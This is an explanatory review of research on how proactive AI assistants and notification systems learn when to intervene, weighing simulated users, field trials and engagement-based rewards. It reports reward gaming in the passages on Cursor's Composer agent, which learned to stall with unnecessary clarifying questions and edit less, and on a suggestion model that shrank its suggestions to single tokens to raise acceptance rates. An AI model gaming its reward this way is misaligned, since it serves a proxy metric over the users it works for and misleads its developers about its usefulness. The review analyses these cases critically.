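Suppose interventions are welcome at 1% of all moments, but were welcome on two of the four mornings when Omar had just started breakfast at eight. The estimate for that situation is (2 + 2.5 × 0.01) / (4 + 2.5), or 31%. Its standard deviation is 17 points, so the score is 1.8. If the pattern holds for two weeks, with interventions welcome on seven of 14 mornings, the estimate rises to 43% and its standard deviation falls to 12 points, so the score doubles to 3.6.

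EOPA's threshold is whatever value gives a good F1 score, not the action threshold from Horvitz's rule, so it doesn't reflect how bad an unwanted intervention is for each user.

To score the method, the researchers had a large language model, Qwen3.5, read each persona's preferences and mark the moments when an intervention would be welcome. Over 14 simulated days, it marked 1,814 of 160,632 steps, or about four a day for each persona.

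### The results in absolute terms

EOPA's F1 score was 30.46%, compared with 10.66% for the best competitor, Reflexion, in which a language model writes notes about its past performance and reads them later. The computing time for each day's adaptation fell from 11.41 seconds to 0.39, since updating counts doesn't require a language model. This speedup matters for running an assistant on a phone but doesn't affect how many days of feedback the assistant needs.

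Although EOPA gained 20 points over a weak competitor, it was still a weak assistant, with a precision of 24.89% and a recall of 41.10%. For a typical persona, this means about 94 interventions in two weeks, of which 23 were welcome. That share is far below both Omar's and Ruth's thresholds, so both would be better off with an assistant that never intervened. Most of the mistakes were not near misses, since accepting any intervention within five minutes of a marked moment raises F1 only to 33.54%.

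ProPerAssistant did far worse on this test, with a precision of 1.36%, compared with about 1.13% for speaking at random. The comparison is a little unfair because ProPerAssistant ran on a much smaller language model than in the original study. But the result also shows how much the score depends on which model defines the users' preferences. ProPerAssistant had been trained on Gemini's ratings to speak about six times an hour, while Qwen marked about four welcome moments a day for the same personas.

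The researchers also built EOPA up one part at a time:

| Version | F1 |
|---|---|
| The user's overall rate only | 1.13% |
| Adding counts by time of day and stage of activity | 17.57% |
| Adding smoothing and weighting by certainty | 25.81% |
| Adding the type of activity | 28.95% |
| Adding recalibration of the weight and threshold | 30.46% |

Most of the improvement came from using the time of day and the stage of the activity. Simulated users may make this approach look better than it would with real people, whose days are less regular. Preferences like Ryan's include particular hours, and a language model that marks moments from such a description will probably follow those hours.

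### Feedback after every silence

EOPA's performance improved sharply over the first four simulated days and then levelled off. In the first three days, its score passed the threshold at 6% of welcome moments. That share rose to 46% over the next four days and 53% in the second week. In the second week, EOPA also made about seven unwelcome interventions a day.

Four days would be fast for a real assistant, but EOPA receives a label after every decision, including decisions to stay silent. By the end of the fourth day, it had over 1,400 labels. In the first three days it intervened only about twice a day, so a user who reacted only to interventions would have provided about six labels instead of nearly 1,100. EOPA also doesn't explore randomly when deciding when to intervene, so if it received feedback only on interventions, it could easily get stuck staying silent.

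The researchers tested what happens when some of the feedback is missing.

| Labels kept | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24.89% | 41.10% | 30.46% |
| 75% | 23.33% | 35.32% | 27.30% |
| 50% | 24.27% | 29.16% | 25.56% |
| 25% | 16.83% | 12.50% | 13.35% |

They conclude that EOPA copes well with moderate gaps in feedback, and it beat Reflexion even when EOPA had a quarter of the labels and Reflexion had all of them. However, they deleted labels at random. A quarter of the labels is still about 90 a day, and nearly all of these follow a silence, which is where a real user would leave them out. Deleting every label that follows a silence would be a much harder and more realistic test.

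Both studies also limit the assistant to making a suggestion or staying silent. They can show it learning when and how often to speak, but not learning whether Ruth wants a question, a draft or a finished invitation.

### Users who never leave

Simulated users tolerate almost any number of poor suggestions. Nearly half of ProPerAssistant's suggestions on the first day scored below 3 out of 4. At 24 suggestions an hour, that is about 175 poor suggestions before its first training session. If each had a 1% chance of making a real user switch the assistant off, 83% of users would have done so by then. EOPA intervenes much less often, but with the same 1% chance, its 70 or so unwelcome interventions would still lose about half of its users in two weeks.

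EOPA's simulated users don't change their minds either, because the marked moments stay fixed for the whole test. EOPA never reduces its old counts, which is sensible when preferences are constant. If Omar wanted less help after changing jobs, the old counts would slow the assistant's adjustment. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list other things their simulated phone users may lack, including fatigue, moods and multitasking. Their simulation also leaves out differences in trust, such as some people's tendency to accept proposals without checking them.

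### Comparisons with real people

*Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of simulated and human reactions to unrequested help. The researchers compared simulated players with 45 people who played a cooking game while an AI assistant watched and offered guidance. Before playing, the participants said whether they wanted step-by-step guidance or interruptions only when necessary. Afterwards, the researchers judged trust from the participants' conversations with the assistant.

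| Measure | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant messages that got a prompt reply | 2% | 79% |
| Suggested ingredients picked up soon afterwards, high trust | 32% | 33% |
| The same, low trust | 24% | 20% |
| Index of ignored interruptions, wanted step-by-step help | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| The same, wanted only necessary interruptions | 0.55 | 0.28 |

The simulated users followed suggestions about as often as people did, but they talked about the suggestions constantly, while people said little. Zheng and colleagues suspect the simulated users talked so much because the system kept prompting the model to consider speaking. The human participants had to type replies on the same keyboard they were using to cook, which may have made them unusually quiet. Still, an assistant that learned only from replies would learn almost nothing from these people, even though their actions showed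 whether they were taking its advice.

Simulated users were better at reproducing differences between people. Among both simulated and real users, those who wanted fewer interruptions ignored more of them. The study reports a similarity of 0.82 on this measure, but that figure only compares the gap between users who wanted fewer interruptions and those who wanted more. The overall rates at which simulated and real users ignored interruptions were far apart, and an assistant's threshold for acting depends on those rates.

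Those levels also change with the model that plays the user. Nathani and colleagues tested four assistants with three models as the user. GPT-5-mini accepted 71% of GPT-5's proposals, Qwen 3 4B accepted 77% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet accepted only 35%. By Omar's standard of 50%, GPT-5 would be worth having in the first two tests and harmful in the third. Claude's proposals had the highest acceptance rate every time. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen swapped places when Qwen played the user, although the paper says that the ranking of assistants stayed the same. Simulations therefore seem more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how often people will accept help.

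Simulated users may also be too good at spotting mistakes. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compares real users' replies with simulated ones in conversations where a chatbot had just challenged or endorsed the user's view. After a challenge, one GPT-based simulator disputed the chatbot 21% of the time when the chatbot was right and 49% when it was wrong, while real users did so 19% and 24% of the time. The chats didn't involve proactive help, but if people are as bad at telling good drafts from bad ones, an assistant will learn much less each time a real user accepts or dismisses a draft than it does with a simulated user, and learning will take longer than simulations suggest. Real users also pushed back more after a challenge (20.5%) than after an endorsement (8.2%), whereas this simulator pushed back equally often after both. Three other simulators came close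 to real users on that comparison, so Huang recommends checking each simulator separately.

Simulated users can also be more polite than people. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which compared simulated and human users of AI agents, 39% of the simulated users' turns contained politeness markers such as "please" or "thank you", versus 20% of the human users' turns. The simulated users also asked questions about twice as often. Telling them to be less polite narrowed some of the gaps between simulated and human results.

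Training on simulated users can still be useful. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports that an assistant learned about asking questions from simulated users, and that this carried over to real people to some extent. However, people answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, an effect the simulation's simple model of impatience wasn't designed to capture. The researchers suspect that people stop answering once they feel they have said enough, and suggest including this in the next simulation. Xuan and colleagues treat their simulated results as evidence of how their method behaves, not as estimates of how much real users would benefit.

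## Field trials and usage records of assistants that adapt

The Calendar Apprentice, an early assistant from Carnegie Mellon University that learned from real people how to schedule their meetings, ran for much longer than most of the recent trials. *Experience With a Learning Personal Assistant* (Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues, 1994) describes it after about five user-years of use, added up across all its users. When someone entered a meeting, the program suggested details such as its length and location, and the user kept or corrected them. The program regularly relearned its rules from these decisions, but many of its suggestions were still wrong. Its accuracy dropped when a new semester changed people's routines, then recovered as it collected new examples.

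A learner that uses recent data can't avoid some of this delay. If Ruth has ten meetings a week and a program learns from her last 120, it takes six weeks after a change for half of its examples to reflect her new routine. Learning from only the last 30 would cut this to a week and a half, but the program would have very few examples of each kind of meeting.

The Calendar Apprentice learned what to suggest, not whether the user wanted a suggestion.

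### How Coco learns when to step in

Coco, the desktop assistant that Shao and colleagues built, learns when to offer help. Its observer is a language model that can read images and runs on the user's machine. Every few seconds, it receives recent screenshots, the user's clicks and keystrokes, and notes from earlier activity. It briefly describes what the user is doing and probably wants, gives a reason for or against helping, and then decides whether to help. If it decides to help, a second agent prepares the help.

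The user first sees a small pop-up with a line about the offer and a button marked "Help me with this". Coco counts a click on the button as acceptance and everything else as rejection, including a pop-up that disappears untouched. This amounts to assuming that users see every pop-up. If Ruth misses one because she is looking at a printout, Coco learns that she didn't want help.

To avoid gradually ceasing to offer help, Coco also searches for missed opportunities. The same model later rereads the record for signs that the user needed help, such as repeating an operation, getting stuck or opening a chatbot. It must support each opportunity with at least three observations. It then finds the earliest moment when the need was recognisable but Coco stayed silent, and marks it as a mistake. The model could misread these signs, since someone who formats references by hand every week may prefer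 to do it that way. Coco could detect this preference only by offering help and being refused.

For each decision it now considers wrong, the observer rewrites its description and reverses its answer. Coco can learn from these corrected examples in two ways:

- **Rewriting the prompt.** Coco keeps up to 50 short rules about the user in the observer's instructions. A language model examines the mistakes in each batch of examples, then adds, changes or deletes rules. People can read the result.
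- **Light fine-tuning.** Coco trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original model unchanged. This method, called LoRA, needs far less computing power than retraining the whole model.

### Results for four personas

Shao and colleagues tested both methods on OSWorld-Persona, a benchmark they made from recordings of 108 long computer tasks. They wrote four personas and used a language model, Kimi-K2.6, to label when each would want help. They kept only the labels that Kimi repeated in two further runs, and people reviewed the moments marked as needing help. They trained the observer on the first 70% of each persona's examples and tested it on the rest.

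The table shows F1 scores for Qwen-3.5-9B, the smallest of the three observer models and the one on which Coco did best overall. The last column gives the score for an assistant that offers help at every opportunity. That score isn't from the study but is calculated from the number of test moments that called for help.

| Persona | Moments when help was wanted | Before learning | Rewritten prompt | Light fine-tuning | Always offering help |
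|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager to delegate | 81% | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Automation first | 42% | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Reserved, prefers drafts | 13% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Wants to learn | 4% | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Average | 35% | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the two personas who wanted the most help. The untrained observer hardly ever offered any, which left a lot of room to improve results for them by offering more. Results for the two who wanted the least help improved little or not at all. The other two observer models showed much the same pattern, apart from one clear gain for the reserved persona. These comparisons are also imprecise, because the persona who wanted to learn needed help at only ten of 285 test moments, so one more or one fewer correct offer changes recall by ten percentage points.

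Offering more help also produced more false alarms. Before learning, the observer intervened at 5% of the moments when the persona wanted no help. After learning, this rose to 25% with the rewritten prompt and 23% with fine-tuning. Shao and colleagues point out that precision, the share of offers that were welcome, also improved, from 42% to 48% on average with the rewritten prompt. That is still below Omar's threshold of 50%.

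The last column of the table suggests that F1 is a poor measure of whether Coco had learned anything. Accuracy, the share of moments when the observer's yes or no matched the label, is a clearer measure. Rewriting the prompt raised accuracy from 65% to 78%, whereas always offering help would have scored 35%. However, always helping the eager persona and never helping the other three would have scored 81%. Coco was more useful to the automation-first persona, who would have got no help under that rule. Still, much of the benchmark score depends on knowing roughly how much help each person wants, which a single setup question might reveal.

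For the reserved persona, the untrained observer given a written description of the persona's preferences outperformed both learning methods, with an F1 of 0.32. The benchmark also provides the right answer for each of the 509 to 660 training moments per persona, including those when the observer stayed silent. It therefore tests how well Coco learns from good labels, not how well Coco can get such labels from clicks and missed opportunities.

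### A week with ten people

In the user study, ten people used Coco with the prompt-rewriting method for a week during their normal computer work. Shao and colleagues calculated an approximate F1 score from the participants' actual reactions. A thumbs-up on a suggestion counted as a success. A thumbs-down, a dismissal or an ignored pop-up counted as a false alarm, and a direct request to Coco while it was silent counted as a missed opportunity. The average score rose from 0.199 to 0.515.

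On the first day, six of the ten people scored zero because Coco made no suggestions they found helpful. The average was 0.199, so the other four must have averaged about 0.50, close to the final average for everyone. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from those six, who all later received some useful suggestions. An observer that became less cautious with everybody, without learning anything about any individual, might have produced a similar increase.

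The study had no control group to rule this out. Coco's memory also filled up during the week, which gave the observer more context even if its rules stayed the same. In the benchmark, removing that context lowered the F1 score from 0.48 to 0.39. People also adapted to Coco. One participant accepted an offer of quiz questions while studying, liked them, and kept using them on later days. Coco became better at predicting her behaviour partly because it had given her a new habit.

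The work itself can also change the score. Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, tested a programming assistant that did not adapt to its users. Over five days, 15 developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions it made just after they saved finished work to the project's history. They dismissed 62% of the suggestions it made to follow up on an edit they had just turned down. If Coco's users reached more natural stopping points later in the week, their scores could have risen without any learning.

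The approximate F1 score also leaves out occasions when people want help but don't ask for it, as Shao and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose Omar gives five suggestions a thumbs-up, rejects five and asks for help four times. His score is 10 / (10 + 5 + 4), or 0.53. If he wanted help on ten more occasions but said nothing, his true score is 10 / 29, or 0.34. The score can also rise for the wrong reason. If Omar stops asking for help because he has lost interest in Coco, his score rises to 10 / 15, or 0.67.

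The study's clearest examples of learned preferences come from one of the researchers, who used Coco for a week separately from the ten participants. By day 2, Coco had learned that a visible "TODO" often meant help was welcome and that technical output meant it should stay quiet. By day 5, it offered help when the user was filling in a "TODO", but not when the user was scrolling through the document to check it. By day 7, it distinguished between writing missing text, where the user welcomed help, and adding verified material, which the user preferred to do alone. This last rule is close to a real initiative preference because it identifies work the user wants to do without help. But it describes one person who knew how the system worked, and the example doesn't show how often the rule led to the right decision.

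Users can normally edit or reject the rules, but the researchers switched off editing during the trial so that the results would reflect only what Coco learned by itself. Several participants wanted to see more of what it had learned and have more control over it.

A better trial would compare Coco with an identical copy that doesn't learn. Xuan and colleagues did something similar in their storyboard study. They told participants they were comparing preset "personalities" so that nobody would expect one version to improve. A stricter control would give each person a Coco trained on somebody else's reactions. If that version did as well as one trained on the person's own reactions, the gain would have little to do with individual preferences.

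Longer trials with comparison conditions don't necessarily show whether an assistant's learning helps. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that asks people what they intend to do, watches their screens, nudges them when they get distracted and uses their feedback to improve its judgments. Over three weeks, 22 people used this assistant, a simple reminder program and a program that only logged their activity. By a language model's estimate, they were off task 10.4% of the time with the assistant and 16.6% with the reminder program. This is good evidence for the assistant as a whole, but neither comparison program was the same assistant with learning switched off, so we don't know how much the feedback contributed.

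### Code suggestions

Programming tools can collect far more reactions than a desktop assistant. When a programmer pauses, GitHub Copilot suggests code in grey text ahead of the cursor, and the programmer presses a key to accept it or keeps typing. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied two weeks of these reactions from 535 people at Microsoft, who saw about 169,000 suggestions.

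Horvitz was one of the researchers, and their rule resembles his from 1999. Showing a suggestion costs the programmer some time to check it, v, and sometimes a wait while it loads, l. If she accepts it, she spends time e editing it instead of time w writing the code herself. With p as the chance that she accepts, a suggestion saves time on average when

p > (v + l) / (w − e).

If checking takes three seconds, writing takes 20, editing takes five and there is no wait, the threshold is 3 / (20 − 5), or 20%. The quantities in the rule can be measured in principle here, which is rare. But Mozannar and colleagues could barely predict even the checking time, so they trained a model to predict p and hid suggestions that programmers were unlikely to accept.

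Identifying the programmer improved the model's predictions only slightly. The researchers measured how often the model scored an accepted suggestion higher than a rejected one, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 78.0% for programmers new to the model and 79.5% when the model had earlier data from the same programmers and was given their identities. The model already used each person's last few reactions, which may have captured much of the difference between programmers.

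The programmer's activity at the time seemed to matter much more. In an earlier study, 21 people reviewed their sessions and labelled what they had been doing or thinking at each point. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of predicted acceptances from 62% to 84%. The labels were made in hindsight, so a live system would probably gain less. Still, for small suggestions like these, learning to recognise a good moment may be worth more than learning each user's habits.

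Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its suggestion model directly on such reactions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. The average reward from showing a suggestion is positive when the user is more than 25% likely to accept it. This is Horvitz's rule with B = 0.75 and C = 0.25. During training, the model varies its behaviour at random, and choices that earn high rewards become more likely. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next step.

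That speed comes from combining everyone's reactions. A mistaken suggestion inconveniences each person very little, and the model gets far more data than Ruth could provide in a lifetime. But the same reward applies to everybody, so the model doesn't learn from it that Ruth's threshold is three times as high as the one in the example.

### Fewer suggestions, accepted more often

Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, if users accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, the new model would make 79 suggestions in the same situations, and users would still accept about 30 but reject 49 instead of 70. They would get as much help with fewer distractions if the accepted suggestions were equally useful.

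A filter can also raise the acceptance rate while hiding suggestions that programmers would have accepted. Mozannar and colleagues tested their filter on past data that included programmers' reactions to the suggestions it would have hidden. The table gives the results per 100 suggestions originally shown, with accepted and rejected counts calculated from the study's figures.

| Filter | Hidden | Accepted | Rejected | Acceptance rate |
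|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.5 | 77.5 | 22.5% |
| Mild | 25.3 | 21.2 | 53.5 | 28% |
| Strong | 52.9 | 17.9 | 29.2 | 38% |

The study reports the last rate as 45.6%, a likely overestimate. The strong filter removes 48 rejected suggestions, but it also removes almost five accepted ones, a fifth of all those accepted. The filter is worth using if the harm from a rejected suggestion is more than about a tenth of the benefit from an accepted one. Someone who barely notices the grey text would be better off without the strong filter, even though it produces the highest acceptance rate.

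Once such a filter is running, programmers can't react to the suggestions it hides, so its mistakes become harder to find. Mozannar and colleagues recommend a keyboard shortcut that shows the hidden suggestion anyway, which would help the programmer and give the system some evidence about what it had wrongly hidden.

Optimizing for acceptance can also make suggestions worse. The researchers took 164 programming problems with known solutions and used a model trained on acceptances to select how much of the correct code to show. When the prompt already included at least the first line of the solution, the model selected no more than the first fifth of the remaining code for over 60 problems. For at least 40 of them, it selected a single token. A short piece is more likely to be entirely right, so people accept it more often, but it saves them less work. The model was trained only on Copilot's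 suggestions, which may have been short. Cursor says its actual reward takes the size of a suggestion into account.

Cursor later trained its coding agent, Composer, in a similar way, and it found a different way to avoid rejection. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Composer began asking clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because the reward never penalised it for code it hadn't written. Questions are useful when a request is unclear, but the reward encouraged Composer to ask them more and more often. Its rate of editing fell until the team noticed and changed the reward. Composer had moved to a lower initiative level without any sign that users wanted it to. In the earlier example, an unnecessary question counted as a loss of 0.2 for Omar, and a reward that leaves out this loss does nothing to discourage such questions.

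Jackson and colleagues also tracked what happened after users received the agent's work. In a controlled comparison, edits from an updated Composer stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These measures reflect usefulness better than clicks do, because users often delete bad code that they accepted in a hurry. The updated version also responded 10.3% faster, so shorter waits may explain some of the drop in complaints.

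## Notification systems trained on engagement

Push notifications reach people when the app is closed and they are doing something else, whereas Cursor's suggestions reach people who already have its editor open. Deciding whether to send a notification is therefore similar to the decision a proactive assistant has to make. Social networks and learning apps already use software to decide this, and LinkedIn's system alone serves hundreds of millions of users. Notification systems are probably the largest deployed case of software learning how often to approach each person.

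Most of these systems work in roughly the same way:

1. **Candidate.** Something happens that the app could mention, such as a colleague's work anniversary.
2. **Prediction.** A model estimates how this user would respond. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* lists some of the signals Facebook uses to predict a click, including how many notifications from the same person, group or page the user has clicked before.
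3. **Decision.** The system sends the notification if its score is high enough. Otherwise it drops the notification or holds it for later.
4. **Reward.** The system turns what the user did next into a number and learns from it.

Clicks are the obvious reward for training a notification system, but people also click on notifications that don't change what they do. Ruth might click on half of an app's notifications when she would have opened the app anyway. Meta (2022) describes choosing the Instagram notifications that changed people's behaviour most. This approach sent substantially fewer notifications than a model that predicted clicks, and engagement didn't decline.

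### Duolingo's reminders

The language-learning app Duolingo sends learners a daily practice reminder chosen from a pool of pre-written messages. *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications* (Yancey and Settles, 2020) describes the bandit algorithm that chooses each message. The algorithm receives a reward when the learner completes a lesson. The data Duolingo released with the paper record whether the learner responded within two hours.

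"Sleeping" refers to messages that aren't always available. Some make sense only on Mondays, or only for learners who have bet on keeping up a daily practice streak. This makes raw success rates misleading. Suppose 60% of learners with long streaks do a lesson after one message, and 59% do after any other. Among new learners, 12% do a lesson after a second message, and 8% do after any other. The first message has the higher success rate, but the second raises the rate by four percentage points instead of one. Duolingo therefore compares each message only with others sent to the same type of learner.

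"Recovering" refers to messages that lose their effect when repeated and regain it after a rest. According to Duolingo's *Hi, it's Duo*, an analysis of about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days confirmed that new messages work better than familiar ones. The system lowers the score of any message the learner has seen recently, and the penalty fades along the same kind of curve Duolingo uses to model how people forget words. For example, if two messages score 10 and 7, and the penalty starts at 6 and halves every ten days, the better message drops to 4 after use and takes ten days to return to 7, where it ties with the other.

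In live tests, the bandit increased daily users by 0.5% and new-user retention by 2% over what Yancey and Settles call a strong baseline. But the bandit chooses only the wording of a reminder, not whether to send one, so a learner who would prefer no reminders still gets the most effective one available. The reward also doesn't measure annoyance, so a message that guilts people into practising scores as well as one they are glad to get. Lessons are at least something learners signed up for, which is harder to say of visits to a social network.

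### LinkedIn's rewards

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2022) describes a LinkedIn system for notifications that can wait, such as work anniversaries. The system keeps a queue of these for each user, and every few hours it either sends the top one or holds it for later.

The older version of this system estimated the chance that the user would visit LinkedIn soon with and without the notification. It sent the notification if

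[P(visit if sent) − P(visit if not sent)] / P(visit if not sent) > τ,

where τ is a threshold that engineers tuned in live tests. If a notification would raise Ruth's chance of visiting from 60% to 66%, the ratio is 0.1. If it would raise Omar's from 10% to 13%, the ratio is 0.3. With τ at 0.2, only Omar gets the notification. Yuan and colleagues warn that setting τ to zero, which means sending whenever there is any short-term gain, would almost surely annoy people and reduce their visits in the long run.

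The newer version uses reinforcement learning, which judges an action by everything expected to follow from it. The reward is 1 if the user visits before the next decision and 0 otherwise. The system estimates

value of an action = expected reward now + γ × value of the best action next time,

where γ is a number up to 1 that determines how much later visits count. Suppose sending Omar a notification now yields 0.13 visits today and 5.00 later, while holding it yields 0.10 today and 5.05 later. Holding wins by 5.15 to 5.13, even though sending brings more visits today.

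"Offline" means the system learns from stored records instead of experimenting on users while it trains. LinkedIn collected a week of records from a small share of users and made some decisions at random so that the data would cover both choices. But training on records is unreliable. In a simulation, Yuan and colleagues trained 128 versions with different settings, and only 38 did better than the policy that produced the records. So they used the stored data to estimate which version would do best before testing it on real users.

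Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to urgent notifications. Their reward has three parts:

reward = w₁ × visits + w₂ × clicks − w₃ × notifications sent.

The third part is a penalty for every notification sent. With weights of 1 on visits, 0.2 on clicks and 0.05 on the penalty, a notification that adds 0.03 visits and has a 10% chance of a click scores 0.03 + 0.02 − 0.05 = 0, which is borderline. Doubling the weight on visits would make it worth sending. In tests on stored data, Prabhakar and colleagues likewise found that a higher weight on visits led to policies that sent more notifications.

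They also compared ordinary training with a conservative method. When the records contain few examples of an action in some situation, the system has to estimate its value from little evidence, and some estimates will be too high. A system that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick these overestimated actions. The conservative method lowers the estimates for actions that the records don't support well. The table shows how each system changed LinkedIn's results compared with the version it was meant to replace.

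| Measure | Non-urgent notifications | Wider system, ordinary training | Wider system, conservative training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | +0.30% | No significant change | +0.24% |
| Weekly users | Not reported | −0.69% | +0.18% |
| Notifications sent | −3.49% | +7.72% | −1.73% |
| Click rate | +4.53% | −7.79% | +2.26% |
| Users unfollowing notifications | −4.37% | Not reported | Not reported |

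The ordinary version sent nearly 8% more notifications and lost weekly users, even though its reward function penalized each notification. So a system can contact people too often because it overestimates the value of actions it has rarely tried, even if its reward function discourages frequent contact.

Most of the 4.37% drop in unfollowing came from sending fewer notifications, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. Unfollowing per notification fell by only about 1%, so the overall drop is weak evidence that people were happier.

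Neither reward directly penalizes annoying someone, prompting a visit they regret or leading them to turn notifications off. Losing users reduces later visits, so the system could learn about annoyance indirectly, but only if the effect shows up within its week of data. The penalty w₃ is a crude version of C, the harm of unwanted help in Horvitz's rule, and applies equally to welcome and unwelcome notifications. LinkedIn chose the weights from earlier experiments and analyses of its own long-term goals. If Ruth minds interruptions three times as much as Omar, the reward reflects that only if she also visits less.

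### Recent systems

Twitter developers O'Brien, Wu and colleagues also caution in *Is now a good time?* that too many notifications may lead people to disable them. They report that their reinforcement-learning system improved user retention. Later work has mostly refined the score.

Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) says that models trained on clicks and time spent can send people too many notifications about the same friend or from the same part of the app. Instagram now multiplies each notification's score by a penalty for each way it resembles a recent one. If a notification scores 0.8 but repeats both the author (a 30% penalty) and the type of content (20%), its score falls to 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.45, and a fresh notification with a score of 0.5 goes out instead. Meta reports fewer notifications and a higher click rate but gives no figures.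 The penalties currently measure only repetition, so a varied stream of notifications can still be unwelcome. Meta plans to make the penalties stronger when a user has received many notifications in quick succession, which would bring the score closer to accounting for interruption.

*HGenPush* (2026) describes a notification system for Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, that learns from what people do after they click as well as from the clicks themselves. A click on a misleading title would therefore no longer count as a complete success. Compared with a version trained only on clicks, the system increased the share of videos that people watched to the end by 0.90% and the rate of likes by 0.75%. In a separate comparison with Kuaishou's existing system, an early version raised the click rate by 0.998%, daily users by 0.126% and time in the app by 0.095%. The last two increases are smaller partly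 because those figures include visits that no notification prompted. Even so, the click rate alone would exaggerate how much had changed.

### When a year reverses the result of a month

Companies usually test such changes for a week or two before launching them, according to Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. A test that short can't detect annoyance that builds up slowly.

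*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, describes the best-known example. For more than a year, Facebook ran an experiment that filtered notifications so that people received only relevant ones. Time spent on Facebook fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. The paper's short summary doesn't give the size of the change. People got fewer notifications as well as more relevant ones, so the later gain may have come from either change.

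A reversal like this can mislead a company. Suppose filtering notifications immediately reduces time spent by 1%, because people miss some reminders to visit. It also makes notifications more trustworthy, which eventually adds 3%, half of it in the first six months. A two-week test would show a loss of about 0.8%, and the company would probably drop the idea. If it kept filtering, time spent would return to its original level after about three and a half months and eventually be 2% higher.

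Other experiments have found similar reversals. Facebook removed some quality rules, including those against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active on most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked sensational videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above the comparison group's after three months.

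Most participants in the 2026 workshop nevertheless thought reversals were rare and that published work overstates them because they make interesting stories. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it could find no experiment in which a significant effect had later become a significant effect in the opposite direction. This is good evidence about ordinary product changes, but the Netflix comparison stops at two months, so it can't rule out effects that take a year to appear. The participants also named changes to content quality as one of the exceptions, and an assistant that stops making its least useful suggestions is making much the same kind of change as Facebook's filter.

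Effects can also change in size without reversing. When Pinterest added badges, the gain in daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5% during an experiment that lasted more than a year. Other effects grow. Workshop participants said that, on social media, a change in how content is ranked can take about a month to reach half its eventual effect on daily users. If the rest arrives at the same proportional rate, a one-week test captures about 15% of the long-run effect and a two-week test about 28%. Yuan and colleagues list their one-week time frame as a limitation, and say that measuring over a period such as a full year would be costly.

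Even a year-long test can optimise for the wrong thing. Facebook measured time spent, and people may spend more time on an app without being better off.

### HeartSteps and randomised prompts

HeartSteps, the walking app on which Tomkins and colleagues based their simulations, comes from a field that measures success with micro-randomised trials. Instead of putting each person in one group for the whole test, as in the experiments above, researchers randomise whether the person gets a prompt at every opportunity. The same person therefore gets a prompt only some of the time, and researchers compare what happens next with and without one.

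*Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* describes the first HeartSteps trial, in which 37 adults wore an activity tracker and used the app for 42 days. Up to five times a day, about two and a half hours apart, the app randomly decided whether to suggest some activity, which allowed up to 210 decisions per person, or 7,770 in total. It sent nothing if the person was unavailable, for example because they were already walking.

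These trials often measure how many steps people take in the half hour after a decision. People who use a walking app presumably want to walk more, and they can't raise this number by tapping a notification. The comparison also doesn't credit the app with walks that people would have taken anyway.

The design measures the average effect much more precisely than the effect on one person. Suppose the app sends a prompt half the time and the number of steps in the next half hour has a standard deviation of 500. If the decisions are independent, 7,770 of them are enough to estimate the average effect to within about 22 steps, with 95% confidence. With one person's 210 decisions, the estimate of the effect on that person is only accurate to within about 135 steps, which could easily be larger than the effect. Six weeks of randomising is therefore not enough to tell whether the prompts work for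 Ruth, unless the app also uses data from other people, as IntelligentPooling does.

Results from such trials are mixed. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity* systematically reviewed apps that try to prompt people at the right moment. Four micro-randomised trials found that people took more steps soon after a prompt, and three found no change. Even a short-term gain doesn't guarantee a more active day, because someone who walks after a prompt may skip a walk they would have taken later. In a combined analysis of four ordinary controlled trials, people with these apps took 534 more steps a day on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 79 fewer to 1,147 more, and results varied a great deal between trials.

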